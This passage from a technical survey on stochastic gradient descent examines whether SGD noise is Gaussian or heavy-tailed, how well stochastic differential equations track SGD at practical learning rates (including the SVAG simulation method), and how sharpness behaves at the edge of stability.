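The evidence shows that the penalty can regularise training, but not that SGD needs it. Li, Malladi and Arora trained networks on CIFAR-10 using full gradients plus Gaussian noise with the same covariance as SGD's. This noise is independent at every step, so it creates no penalty on tr Σ, yet test accuracy was about 89%, similar to SGD's. Accuracy also stayed the same when they shrank the steps towards the SDE at fixed noise strength, which should have removed the finite-step penalty. Geiping and colleagues found that SGD reached 95.70% accuracy with both shuffling and independent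 draws, even though only shuffling puts tr Σ into the drift.

Gradient variance can probably regularise a network through either route. Full-batch training with a penalty regularises through the drift, and Gaussian noise does so through the diffusion. n-step SGD weakens the penalty under shuffling and counteracts the diffusion under independent draws. This would explain why it does worse than SGD, while the small, freshly randomised steps used by Li, Malladi and Arora do not. Huang and Deng likewise present the modified loss as a correction to the SDE for finite learning rates.

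Neither the noise nor the finite step guarantees better generalisation. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies backward error analysis to Adam and finds that the extra terms typically make a norm of the gradient harder to reduce, instead of penalising it. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, found that small batches lose their advantage when the network sees each example only once. In a single pass over synthetic CIFAR images or web text, larger batches gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. When the batch size increased partway through a run, the loss soon followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start. The benefit of small batches therefore seems to depend on repeating the data, which neither the diffusion term nor the penalty explains by itself.

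Comparing two kinds of training, with the same η in their equations and the same length of continuous time, would separate the two routes. The first would use very small steps with fresh noise of covariance ηΣ per unit of time and no penalty. The second would use very small full-batch steps on the modified loss, with the penalty coefficient fixed at η/4 and no noise. Geiping and colleagues came close to the second, but they also clipped the gradients and let the learning rate, and with it the penalty, peak at eight times SGD's value. Without those changes the experiment would take a lot of compute, because the CIFAR-10 run considered earlier lasts 11,700 units of time and full-batch steps of 0.01 would require more than a million passes through the data.

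## Does it matter that gradient noise is not Gaussian?

The derivation of the SDE assumes that the sum of many noisy steps is nearly Gaussian. Some researchers argue that neural networks produce extreme gradients so often that these sums never become Gaussian. If so, the equation's random term should move in jumps.

### When a sum of shocks is not Gaussian

The central limit theorem, which justifies the Brownian motion in the equation, requires the independent shocks to have finite variance. Noise has a heavy tail if the probability of a value larger than r falls only like r^(−α), where α is called the tail index. A smaller α means more extreme values. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Noise with α = 3 also has a heavy tail, but its variance is finite, so its sums still become Gaussian.

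For α below 2, sums of shocks approach an α-stable distribution instead. A sum of K symmetric α-stable shocks has the same distribution as a single shock multiplied by K^(1/α). The Gaussian is the case α = 2, where this factor is √K. With α = 1.1, averaging the gradients of 500 examples would reduce the noise by only 43%, compared with 96% for Gaussian noise.

Brownian motion is a Lévy process. Lévy processes start at 0, their changes over separate intervals are independent, and their changes over intervals of equal length have the same distribution. Brownian motion, with or without a steady drift, is the only Lévy process whose paths never jump. Other Lévy processes include the Poisson process, which jumps up by 1 at random times, and α-stable Lévy motion L, which mixes many tiny jumps with a few very large ones.

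Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed replacing the standard SDE with

dX = −∇f(X)dt + η^((α−1)/α) σ dL,

where σ sets the scale of the noise. At α = 2 the factor in front is √η, as before. At α = 1.1 it is about η^0.09, so lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 would weaken the noise by only a third, instead of by a factor of ten.

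### The dispute over the measurements

Şimşekli and colleagues based their proposal on measurements in fully connected and convolutional networks, mostly with η = 0.1 and B = 500. At regular points in training, they split the data into minibatches and subtracted the full gradient from each minibatch gradient. They joined the entries of the resulting noise vectors into one list, divided it into groups of K₁ numbers, and added up each group. If the numbers are independent α-stable variables with the same scale, the sums are typically K₁^(1/α) times as large as the single numbers, so comparing the two sizes gives an estimate of α.

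The estimates were far below 2. On CIFAR-10 they were 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for convolutional networks large enough to perform well. Changing the batch size hardly affected them. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) repeats this finding.

In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) drew 1,000 minibatches every 100 iterations, projected the noise vectors onto 1,000 random directions, and ran standard tests for a Gaussian distribution along each direction. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training at a batch size of 4,096, only early in training at 256, and never at 32. Results for other networks were similar.

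This pattern is strong evidence against infinite variance. The gradient of a minibatch of 4,096 is the average of the gradients of 128 minibatches of 32, and averages of α-stable variables remain α-stable. If the noise were α-stable at B = 32, it would not look Gaussian at B = 4,096. The test is less sensitive to milder heavy tails in single parameters, because a random projection mixes millions of parameters, which can itself make the result look Gaussian.

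The disagreement comes largely from pooling parameters. Xie and colleagues repeated the earlier measurement on MNIST and found that the noise looked heavy-tailed across parameters in one minibatch, but close to Gaussian across minibatches for batch sizes above 16. Pooling is justified only if every parameter has the same noise distribution, but some parameters have much noisier gradients than others. Suppose the noise is Gaussian for every parameter, with a standard deviation of 1 for 1% of them and 0.01 for the rest. The pooled values then have a kurtosis of about 290, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

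Li, Malladi and Arora proved that the estimator can return anything from 1 to 2 for jointly Gaussian noise, whose true index is 2. If all d parameters have the same variance, every pair has correlation β, and each group contains each parameter once, the average estimate of 1/α is

log(βd² + (1 − β)d)/(2 log d).

With d = 1,000, a correlation of just 0.1 gives α ≈ 1.2. Their more general formula also gives about 1.2 for independent Gaussian noise with the unequal standard deviations above. Both values fall in the range that Şimşekli and colleagues measured. The formula also explains why batch size made so little difference. A larger batch divides the whole covariance matrix by a constant, which leaves the correlations and the ratios between variances unchanged.

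### Tests of single parameters

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, ran formal tests in both directions. They froze the weights of a small network, LeNet, and recorded the gradients of its 62,006 parameters over 5,000 minibatches of 100 CIFAR-10 images. Across parameters, the values were consistent with a power law in 81.8% of minibatches and with a Gaussian in 0.3%. Across minibatches, the values were consistent with a Gaussian for 66.8% of parameters and with a power law for none. (The paper states the decision rule for its Gaussian test backwards, but the percentages follow the usual rule.)

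If all parameters had Gaussian noise, a test at the 5% level should accept about 95% of them. By that standard, about a third of LeNet's parameters had noise that was neither Gaussian nor a power law, and the acceptance rate stayed well below 95% even at B = 1,000. The same paper traces the heavy tail across parameters to the noise covariance, whose eigenvalues follow a power law.

Noise can be far from Gaussian and still have finite variance. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) argues that this is true in neural networks, and links how quickly the noise becomes Gaussian to its kurtosis. Averaging B independently drawn examples divides the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) by B. If single-example noise has a kurtosis of 300, the excess is about 9 at B = 32, 1.2 at B = 256 and 0.07 at B = 4,096, which would fit the pattern Panigrahi and colleagues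 found. The excess probably rises late in training, when a few badly fitted examples supply most of the gradient.

Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also measured parameters separately but reached the opposite conclusion. They trained three networks on CINIC10, another set of small images, with B = 400. They then fitted three distributions to the noise of 150 randomly chosen parameters. The average squared errors of the fits were:

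| Network | Gaussian | Stable, same α for all parameters | Stable, separate α for each parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.139 | 0.155 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.115 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.142 | 0.147 | 0.099 |

The original model, with one α for the whole network, fitted worse than a Gaussian in all three cases. Giving each parameter its own α fitted best, but the Gaussian is itself a stable distribution, so letting α vary would improve the fit to any noise that is not exactly Gaussian. The fit to a histogram also depends mostly on its centre, so a good fit does little to establish whether the variance is infinite. The table is therefore good evidence that the noise is not Gaussian, but only weak evidence for Lévy motion.

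The case for heavy tails is stronger in language models. Li, Malladi and Arora cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that the estimated noise variance stabilized for an image classifier but not for the language model BERT, even after 10 million samples. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy tails across minibatches when training a small GPT on web text. It estimates the tail index with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues, so the numerical value is less reliable than the finding that the tails are heavy. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) treats heavy-tailed noise as a prominent feature of language model training and connects it to the heavy-tailed distribution of the data.

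Gradient noise can be measured more cleanly by fixing the weights and comparing each minibatch gradient with the exact gradient over the training set. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for language model fine-tuning, using minibatches of four examples and recording the length of the difference between the two gradients. This avoids treating separate parameters as repeated samples of the same variable.

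### Heavy-tailed weights from ordinary noise

The distribution of the weights can develop heavy tails even if the noise in each step has none. This happens when the noise grows with the distance from the minimum. A large displacement then makes the noise in the next step larger, and a run of such steps can carry the weights very far from the minimum.

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) illustrates this with a regression on one weight w. The input z and the target y are independent standard Gaussians, so the best weight is 0. Each step of SGD replaces w by

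(1 − ηz²)w + ηzy.

At any fixed w, every moment of this step is finite. But the factor 1 − ηz² occasionally exceeds 1 in absolute value, and multiplying such factors over many steps gives the long-run distribution of w a power-law tail. The tail index is the positive number κ for which the average of |1 − ηz²|^κ equals 1. At η = ½ it is about 2.90, so the long-run variance of w is finite but its fourth moment is not.

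The standard SDE also produces a power law here. The variance of the gradient noise is 2w² + 1, which gives

dw = −w dt + √(η(2w² + 1)) dW.

Setting the probability current to zero gives a stationary density proportional to (1 + 2w²)^(−1−1/(2η)), whose tail index is 1 + 1/η. At η = ½ this is 3, close to the true value of 2.90. At η = 0.1 the SDE gives 11 and the SGD recursion gives about 17, so the SDE's tail is heavier than SGD's, though both are too light to notice in practice.

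*Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, 2024) proves a more general version for least squares with at least twice as many examples as parameters. If the model cannot fit the data exactly and the learning rate is below an explicit bound, every moment of the SDE's solution is finite at any finite time, but some moments of its stationary distribution are infinite. The heavy tail therefore takes time to develop. In the one-weight example at η = ½, the fourth moment grows like e^(2t). If the model can fit the data exactly, the weights converge to an exact fit, so there is no heavy tail in the limit.

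Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*, give explicit bounds on the tail index for least squares. They simplify the covariance by making it proportional to the loss times the Hessian, much as Mori and colleagues do. Without weight decay, their upper bound is

1 + 2B/(ηh),

where h is the sharpness. With η = 0.1 and h = 10, it is 3 at B = 1 and 21 at B = 10. The weights therefore have heavier tails at large learning rates, small batches and sharp minima. In their experiments, the bounds were usually close to the tail index of SGD itself. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) had already related the tail to these quantities, but Jiao and Keller-Ressel describe that account as qualitative.

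Jiao and Keller-Ressel use their result to dispute a 2020 claim by Şimşekli and others that no SDE driven by Brownian motion can accurately represent the heavy tails seen in practice. The least-squares results refute the general form of that claim, so heavy-tailed weights are not evidence that modeling SGD requires a Lévy process. Heavy tails are also hard to identify from data. In the one-weight example, where theory guarantees a power law, a likelihood-ratio test on a run of 10 million steps could not rule out a log-normal distribution.

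### Escape by jumping

If the noise were α-stable, SGD would leave minima by a different mechanism. Brownian motion has to climb out of a basin, so the escape time in Kramers' formula grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Lévy motion can cross a barrier of any height in a single jump.

Take one parameter, with the minimum at distance a from both edges of its basin, and noise εL with small ε. Jumps of εL longer than a arrive at a rate proportional to (ε/a)^α. Between large jumps the process returns to the minimum, so the mean escape time is proportional to (a/ε)^α, which depends on the basin's width but not its depth. With a = 1, ε = 0.1 and α = 1.2, (a/ε)^α is about 16. For Brownian noise of strength ε and a barrier of height 0.5, the exponential factor in the mean escape time is e^100.

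Şimşekli and colleagues use this result to explain why SGD tends to end up in wide minima. The time the process spends in each of two neighbouring basins is proportional to d^α, where d is the distance from that basin's minimum to the barrier between them. If one distance is twice the other and α = 1.1, the process spends about 2.1 times as long in the wider basin, whatever the depths. This effect is mild, and it depends on the width of the whole basin, which can be large even if the curvature at the minimum is high. The theory also excludes minima with flat directions, as Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge, although networks with more parameters than examples have many such minima.

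They did see a possible jump early in training. The estimated α fell to its lowest value, and accuracy then suddenly dropped before recovering. They took this as support for the Lévy model but could not tell whether the network had moved to another basin. The low α is weak evidence for the Lévy model because the estimator also gives low values for correlated Gaussian noise.

Real steps also have a limited length, either because the data set is finite or because practitioners clip large gradients. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, analyse SGD whose noise has a power-law tail but whose steps cannot be longer than b. Leaving a basin may then take several large jumps in quick succession. If J is the smallest number that suffices, the escape takes about

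η^−(J(α−1)+1)

steps. The first large jump needs noise of size about 1/η, which has a probability of about η^α at each step. SGD drifts back towards the minimum within about 1/η steps, so each further jump has to arrive within that time, which has a probability of about η^(α−1).

With α = 1.5 and η = 0.01, escape takes about 1,000 steps if one jump is enough, 10,000 if it takes two, and 100,000 if it takes three. Wang and Rhee prove that as η shrinks, clipped SGD spends almost all its time at the widest minima, meaning those that take the most jumps to escape. Without clipping, one jump is always enough, so SGD keeps visiting every basin. In a simulation with four minima, clipped heavy-tailed noise kept SGD near the two wider ones, while light-tailed noise left it trapped in a narrow one.

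Wang and Rhee turned this into a training method that makes the gradient noise more heavy-tailed and then clips the steps. In their deep-learning experiments, the method reached flatter solutions with better test performance than standard SGD. This suggests that adding heavy tails can be useful, but it does not show that ordinary minibatch noise already has this effect.

### Replacing the noise with a Gaussian

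The most direct way to find out whether the shape of the noise matters is to change it and keep the covariance. Li, Malladi and Arora did this in the CIFAR-10 runs with matched Gaussian noise mentioned earlier. Each step of this noisy gradient descent is

x(k+1) = x(k) − η∇f(x(k)) + ηΣ(x(k))^½ z(k),

where z(k) is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. They set η = 0.8, cut it to a tenth at step 24,000, and matched the noise to SGD with B = 125. They switched off data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which does not mix the examples in a minibatch.

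SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4% and noisy gradient descent reached 89.3%, with similar training and test curves. Full-batch gradient descent without noise reached only 75.5% at the same learning rate. Li, Malladi and Arora cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who similarly concluded that the covariance of the noise affects test accuracy but its higher moments have little effect.

This is strong evidence that heavy tails were not responsible for SGD's good accuracy in this setting. It is weaker evidence that the network needed any noise, since Geiping and colleagues brought full-batch training close to SGD's accuracy by changing other parts of the procedure. The experiment also does not test the continuous-time approximation, because noisy gradient descent takes steps of the same length as SGD.

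At B = 125, averaging makes the noise more Gaussian, so the result may not hold for batches of a few examples. Similar accuracy also does not imply similar behaviour in rare events. For the two parabolas, the SDE has exactly the right covariance but still predicts escapes that SGD can never make. Li, Malladi and Arora left open how well the SDE describes models with heavier-tailed noise, such as BERT.

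## Does SGD follow the equation at practical learning rates?

The approximation theorems describe what happens as η shrinks, but practitioners train at one fixed learning rate, often close to the largest at which training still works. A quadratic loss gives a first idea of how far SGD and the SDE can differ at such rates, because both can be solved exactly in that case.

### A quadratic loss

Take f = ½ax² with gradient noise of constant variance σ². Each step of SGD multiplies x by 1 − ηa and adds noise of variance η²σ², so the variance V of x settles where V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²σ². This gives

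- SGD: V = ησ²/(a(2 − ηa))
- SDE: V = ησ²/(2a).

For a = σ² = 1 the long-run variances are:

| η | SGD | SDE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 2 | diverges | 1 |

At η = 2, each step flips the sign of x and adds noise of variance 4, so the variance of x grows forever. But the SDE settles at every learning rate, as in the two-parabola example.

The SDE's variance is 1 − ηa/2 times SGD's. The error therefore depends on ηa, not on η alone. It is 5% at ηa = 0.1 and 50% at ηa = 1. A network's curvature differs by direction, so the same learning rate can be small in most directions and large in a few sharp ones.

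When ηa is small, SGD follows the SDE closely. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) calculates the final loss of a quadratic model from the exact recursion for SGD, from the SDE and from simulated runs, and the three results are almost identical.

In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) measured the SDE's error for a language model with 6.6 million parameters. They trained the model with SGD, refined it with 100 full-batch steps, and then started 50 SGD runs from there at each of three learning rates. The curvature in the 20 sharpest directions was between 46.5 and 55.8. At η = 0.01, the variance the SDE predicted along these directions was about 23% too low, close to the 25% that the quadratic formula gives for a curvature of a = 50. At η = 0.001, the SDE's prediction was within 3% of the prediction for discrete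 steps.

This is good evidence for the formula, but they had trained the model at η = 0.05. At that rate, ηa would be between 2.3 and 2.8 in these directions, and SGD on a quadratic loss would diverge. So the experiment confirms the size of the error only at learning rates 5 to 50 times lower than the one used for training.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD*, simulated SGD and its SDE models on quadratic losses at η = 2.1. SGD left the minimum, while the standard SDE and the order-2 SDE stayed near it. The order-2 SDE also failed to leave a saddle point, because its drift along a direction of curvature −1 is (1 − η/2)x. At η = 2.1 this drift is −0.05x, which pulls the process back towards the saddle, whereas SGD multiplies the same displacement by 3.1 at every step.

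### Simulating the SDE with SVAG

No such formula exists for the whole training of a network, and simulating the SDE directly takes a lot of computation because the Euler scheme needs the full gradient and the noise covariance at each of its many small steps. Li, Malladi and Arora found a method that needs less computation, which they call stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG).

SVAG takes l times as many steps as SGD, each with learning rate η/l. Every step draws two independent minibatches, with losses F₁ and F₂, and uses the gradient of

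w₁F₁ + w₂F₂, where w₁ = (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and w₂ = (1 − √(2l − 1))/2.

For l = 1 the weights are 1 and 0, which is ordinary SGD. For l = 32 they are about 4.47 and −3.47, so the step mostly follows an amplified difference between the two minibatch gradients. The weights always sum to 1, which leaves the mean gradient unchanged. Their squares sum to l, which multiplies the covariance of the gradient noise by l.

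An SVAG step therefore has mean −(η/l)∇f and covariance (η/l)² × lΣ = η²Σ/l. An Euler step of length η/l for the SDE has exactly the same mean and covariance. To show that SVAG approaches the SDE, one also has to check two smaller differences:

- The noise in an SVAG step need not be Gaussian. The cubes of the weights add up to (3l − 1)/2, so the third moment of the noise in a step is about 1.5η³/l² times that of the gradient noise. The fourth moment also shrinks like 1/l².
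- The SDE's drift and diffusion change during a step, while SVAG's stay fixed. Over a time of η/l, this changes the mean and covariance by amounts of size 1/l².

The swapping argument from the order-1 theorem then applies. Replacing one SVAG step by the SDE changes the final average of a smooth test function by at most a constant times 1/l². There are lT/η steps, so the total change is at most a constant times 1/l. The learning rate η stays fixed, whereas the theorem about SGD requires η to shrink. The proof uses the same smoothness and Lipschitz conditions as before, and it does not show how large l has to be.

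On the quadratic loss, SVAG's long-run variance is ησ²/(a(2 − ηa/l)). With a = σ² = 1 and η = 1.9, the variance falls from 19 at l = 1 to 1.81 at l = 2, 1.25 at l = 4 and 0.98 at l = 32, close to the SDE's 0.95. At η = 0.1, it hardly changes with l. SVAG can therefore be used as a test, because if a result changes as l grows, SGD does not follow the SDE for that result at that learning rate.

### The results on CIFAR-10

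Li, Malladi and Arora trained PreResNet32, an image classifier with batch normalisation, for 300 epochs with values of l from 1 to 32, and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 250. With B = 128 and η = 0.8, the validation accuracy followed nearly the same curve for every l. With B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, the curves also converged as l grew, but to a different curve from SGD's.

The ratio η/B is the same in both settings, and so is ηΣ. Both therefore have the same SDE, and only SGD's behaviour changed.

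The first result is strong evidence that the SDE describes accuracy well at a learning rate people use. Going from l = 1 to l = 32 shortens the steps from 0.8 to 0.025 and makes the accumulated noise more Gaussian, and neither change affected the accuracy. The earlier comparison with matched Gaussian noise (89.4% against 89.3%) changed the shape of the noise but not the step length. Li, Malladi and Arora report similar agreement for other common vision networks.

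Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues take a similar view of SDEs for several training algorithms. They accept that the approximation can break down at large learning rates, but cite seven papers in which SDEs closely tracked the corresponding algorithms in networks including residual networks and vision transformers. They do not expect much benefit from raising the order of the approximation beyond what is needed to capture the effects of curvature, though those effects turn out to be important.

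### When a normalised network must depart from the SDE

Li, Malladi and Arora also derived a condition under which the SDE must fail. It applies to networks that are trained with weight decay of strength λ and use normalisation that makes the loss independent of the overall size of the weights.

Because every minibatch gradient g is then perpendicular to the weights x, one step of SGD changes |x|² to

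(1 − ηλ)²|x|² + η²|g|².

Weight decay shrinks the weights and the gradient steps lengthen them, until the two effects balance. Let R, G and N be the long-run averages of |x|², |∇f|² and tr Σ. The average of |g|² is G + N, so for small ηλ the balance is

- SGD: 2λR = η(G + N)
- SDE: 2λR = ηN,

where each line uses the averages of its own process. The SDE has no G because a smooth path that always moves at right angles to x stays at the same distance from the origin. A straight step at right angles to x moves slightly outwards.

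Suppose that R and N each agree between the two processes to within a factor of C. Dividing one balance by the other shows that 1 + G/N can then be at most C². The SDE must therefore be wrong about R or N by more than a factor of C whenever

N/G < 1/(C² − 1).

For C = √2, the value that worked well in their experiments, this happens when the squared gradient is larger than the noise variance. A larger batch reduces the noise variance at given weights, which makes failure more likely. Their measurements at equilibrium correctly predicted the failure at B = 1,024.

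The condition can only rule the SDE out, because the SDE may still be wrong in other ways when the noise variance is larger than the squared gradient. The condition also concerns the size of the weights and of the noise, and their link to accuracy is empirical.

The order-2 SDE restores the missing term. For a loss that does not depend on the size of x, the Hessian satisfies ∇²f x = −∇f, so the extra drift −(η/2)∇²f∇f increases |x|² at the rate η|∇f|². Li, Malladi and Arora prove that the two SDEs differ under much the same condition. But they doubt that the correction helps to explain generalisation, because SGD performs worse than the standard SDE when the two differ in this way.

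### The edge of stability

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that during full-batch training of neural networks, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, the curvature above which gradient descent diverges on a quadratic loss. They call this rise progressive sharpening. The sharpness then stays near 2/η while the loss keeps falling unevenly, a regime they named the edge of stability.

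With SGD the sharpness levels off below 2/η, and it does so at lower values for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found another measure of curvature that does settle at 2/η. For a minibatch with gradient g and Hessian H_B, they define

batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[|g|²].

Batch sharpness is the curvature of each minibatch's loss along the step that SGD takes on it, averaged with more weight on minibatches that have large gradients. The step changes that minibatch's loss by about −η|g|² + (η²/2)gᵀH_B g, which is negative on average exactly when the batch sharpness is below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano also prove that if the batch sharpness is sufficiently far above 2/η, the average squared minibatch gradient grows exponentially for a while, even if the ordinary sharpness is below 2/η.

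In the earlier example with losses x² and 0, the sharpness is 1, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 2. The batch sharpness is 2, because only the first example moves x and its curvature is 2. The batch sharpness therefore exceeds 2/η when η is above 1, which is also when SGD diverges.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, mostly on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with a squared-error loss. Batch sharpness typically rose to 2/η and stayed near that value at all batch sizes, while ordinary sharpness settled lower.

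In their most convincing test, they raised η or reduced B in the middle of a run. The loss spiked, and the batch sharpness then returned to 2/η for the current η. The ordinary sharpness had been below both the old and the new value of 2/η, so it could not have caused the spike. These results cover only image classification, mainly at constant learning rates, and do not include momentum or Adam.

A fluctuating loss is not by itself evidence of this regime. On the loss ½ax² with constant noise, SGD fluctuates forever at every stable learning rate, and the batch sharpness equals a. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) gives the same warning and also argues that stability depends on how the Hessian varies between minibatches.

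### Which part of the curvature does the SDE leave out?

Andreyev and Beneventano tested whether noise alone lowers the sharpness by comparing SGD at B = 16 with three kinds of noisy full-batch training. Under SGD, the sharpness settles well below 2/η. It did not do so with isotropic Gaussian noise or with Gaussian noise that kept only the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance. The sharpness did settle well below 2/η in the third version, which gave the training examples random Gaussian weights at each step.

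They conclude that standard SDEs cannot describe where SGD settles, because these models use the average Hessian and ignore how it varies between minibatches. This is true of an SDE with a constant noise covariance. But in the standard SDE, the covariance Σ depends on the parameters and already contains much of this variation. In the example with losses x² and 0, the noise covariance Σ = x² comes entirely from the difference between the curvatures 2 and 0. Schmid and Murray (2026) make this point in *Stochastic learning flow* and attribute the missing instability to the finite length of SGD's steps.

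A model with one parameter separates the two effects. Suppose that the curvature of a minibatch's loss has mean a and variance Γ, and that its slope at the minimum varies independently. Ignashin and colleagues solve this model for both SGD and the SDE. Apart from the constant supply of noise, the average of x² grows or shrinks per unit of continuous time in proportion to

- SGD: −2a + η(a² + Γ)
- full-batch gradient descent: −2a + ηa²
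- SDE: −2a + ηΓ.

A positive value means instability. Full-batch gradient descent has no Γ term, which represents the variation between minibatches. The SDE has the Γ term but not the a² term, which represents the overshoot from taking a finite step on the average loss. If the losses are x² and 0, then a = Γ = 1, so SGD becomes unstable at η = 1, while full-batch gradient descent and the SDE become unstable at η = 2.

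The SDE's error depends strongly on the batch size B, since Γ is inversely proportional to B. If Γ = 9a², SGD becomes unstable at ηa = 0.2 and the SDE at 0.22. If Γ = a²/9, SGD becomes unstable at 1.8 and the SDE at 18. The SDE's stability threshold is therefore nearly right when small batches make the curvature vary a lot, but far too high when batches are large.

The experiment with three kinds of noise does not contradict this. A sum of example gradients with Gaussian weights is Gaussian. If the weights have the same mean and covariance as those from minibatch sampling, the sum has SGD's full noise covariance at every x. The third version is then gradient descent with Gaussian noise whose covariance matches SGD's, and it reproduced the lower sharpness. Andreyev and Beneventano write that injected noise fails even with the same covariance as SGD's, but neither of the two versions that failed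 has that covariance. Their result shows that the covariances and their dependence on x matter. It doesn't show that the noise has to be non-Gaussian, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when the steps become very short.

### The same accuracy at a different sharpness

SVAG does shorten the steps. Its growth rate in the model with one parameter is

−2a + η(Γ + a²/l),

so the a² term fades as l grows. With a = Γ = 1, SVAG becomes unstable at η = 1 for l = 1, at 1.6 for l = 4 and at 1.94 for l = 32. A network that sharpens as it trains could therefore reach a sharper region under SVAG than under SGD.

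The CIFAR-10 curves would not reveal this, because they show validation accuracy, and two networks can classify images equally well at points with quite different curvature. When Yang and colleagues varied η/B, for instance, the flatness of the solutions changed much more than their test accuracy. The success of SVAG at B = 128 is therefore compatible with the failure of the SDE at the edge of stability.

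The SVAG runs also differ from the other experiments in using batch normalisation, where the measured curvature depends on the size of the weights, and in reducing the learning rate towards the end. Measuring the sharpness along SVAG runs as l increases would directly test whether the SDE captures the sharpness of SGD's solutions. If sharpness rises while accuracy stays the same, the SDE is a good model of how well SGD generalises in that setting but not of how flat its solutions are.

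### Equations that keep the finite step

One way to repair the SDE is to change its coefficients. In 2024, Li, Shen and colleagues proposed an SDE whose drift for the quadratic ½ax² is (log(1 − ηa)/η) x. They derive this drift from backward error analysis, but keep the whole series instead of only the first two terms. They also adjust the diffusion, because the drift acts on continuous noise as soon as it enters, whereas SGD adds its noise all at once at the end of a step. With both changes, the long-run variance is exactly ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)).

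For a general loss, the new SDE uses the same formulas with the eigenvalues of the Hessian at each point. It is accurate to order 2, like the earlier order-2 SDE. For convex losses, its main error is of size η² and doesn't grow with the largest curvature L. The main error is of size ηL for the standard SDE and η²L² for the earlier order-2 SDE.

The logarithm is not a real number when ηa exceeds 1, so Li, Shen and colleagues extend the equation to complex numbers. The extended equation matches SGD exactly, including for ηa between 1 and 2, if the loss is quadratic, the noise is constant, and the Hessian and the noise covariance share eigenvectors. But it no longer describes a path through the network's actual weights, so many of the usual tools for SDEs do not apply.

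Ignashin and colleagues give up continuous time instead. They expand the exact change in the probability density p over one step and keep the terms up to η². In one dimension the new density is

p + η(f′p)′ + (η²/2)((Σ + f′²)p)″.

They call this a discrete Fokker–Planck equation. For a quadratic loss it gives SGD's exact variance, including the instability.

Their explanation of why the SDE differs is less convincing. They point out that the f′² term is absent from the SDE's Fokker–Planck equation, but this compares SGD's change over a whole step with the SDE's rate of change at one instant. If the SDE runs for a full time η, the f′² term appears there too, because the drift moves the probability a distance of about ηf′. At order η², the only remaining difference between SGD and the SDE is the drift correction included in the order-2 SDE.

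They also suggest adding f′² to the SDE's diffusion. This gives the right variance on a quadratic, but the SDE then treats full-batch gradient descent as random, although it is deterministic. Heskes explained that this larger diffusion suits only learning steps taken at random times.

Schmid and Murray avoid this problem by following only the mean m and the covariance C of the weights over many runs. Their equations, which they call stochastic learning flow, keep the terms of first order in η. The mean descends the loss

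f(m) + ½ tr(CH),

with C held fixed when taking the gradient, so a wide spread of runs pushes the mean towards lower curvature. The covariance shrinks because of the pull towards the minimum and grows because of the gradient noise, as in the SDE. It also grows through η times the average of H_B C H_B over minibatches, which contains both a² and Γ. The equations for m and C also include a small second time derivative, which corrects for regular, discrete steps.

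These equations reproduce the edge of stability. In full-batch training, once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, any small spread along the sharpest direction grows. The spread then pushes the mean towards lower curvature until the sharpness returns to 2/η. With minibatches, the spread starts to grow at a sharpness of about

2/(η(1 + κ/B)),

where κ is the variance of the single-example curvature divided by its squared mean. For η = 0.01 and κ = 10, this is 152 at B = 32 and 198 at B = 1,000, compared with 200 for full batches. A further correction, from the way gradient noise varies with the third derivative of the loss, changed the threshold by less than 1% in the network they tested.

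Schmid and Murray compared their equations with 800 runs of a linear network with eight weights, and with 256 runs of a small network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They followed the second network's runs for 200 steps. The predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured variance at low and moderate noise. At smaller batch sizes the predictions failed, as the distribution of the runs became strongly non-Gaussian.

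The comparisons of learning curves and average paths used gradient flow as the baseline, not the SDE. They show that including the covariance improves the prediction of the mean, but not how much the finite-step terms improve it. The method is also limited to small networks, because the number of entries in C is the square of the number of parameters.

### How far below 2/η does the sharpness settle?

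Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive a formula for the gap between the sharpness under SGD and 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. Near the edge, one step of SGD gives approximately

- x becomes −(1 + ηy)x plus noise of variance η²σ²
- y increases by η(α − βx²/2).

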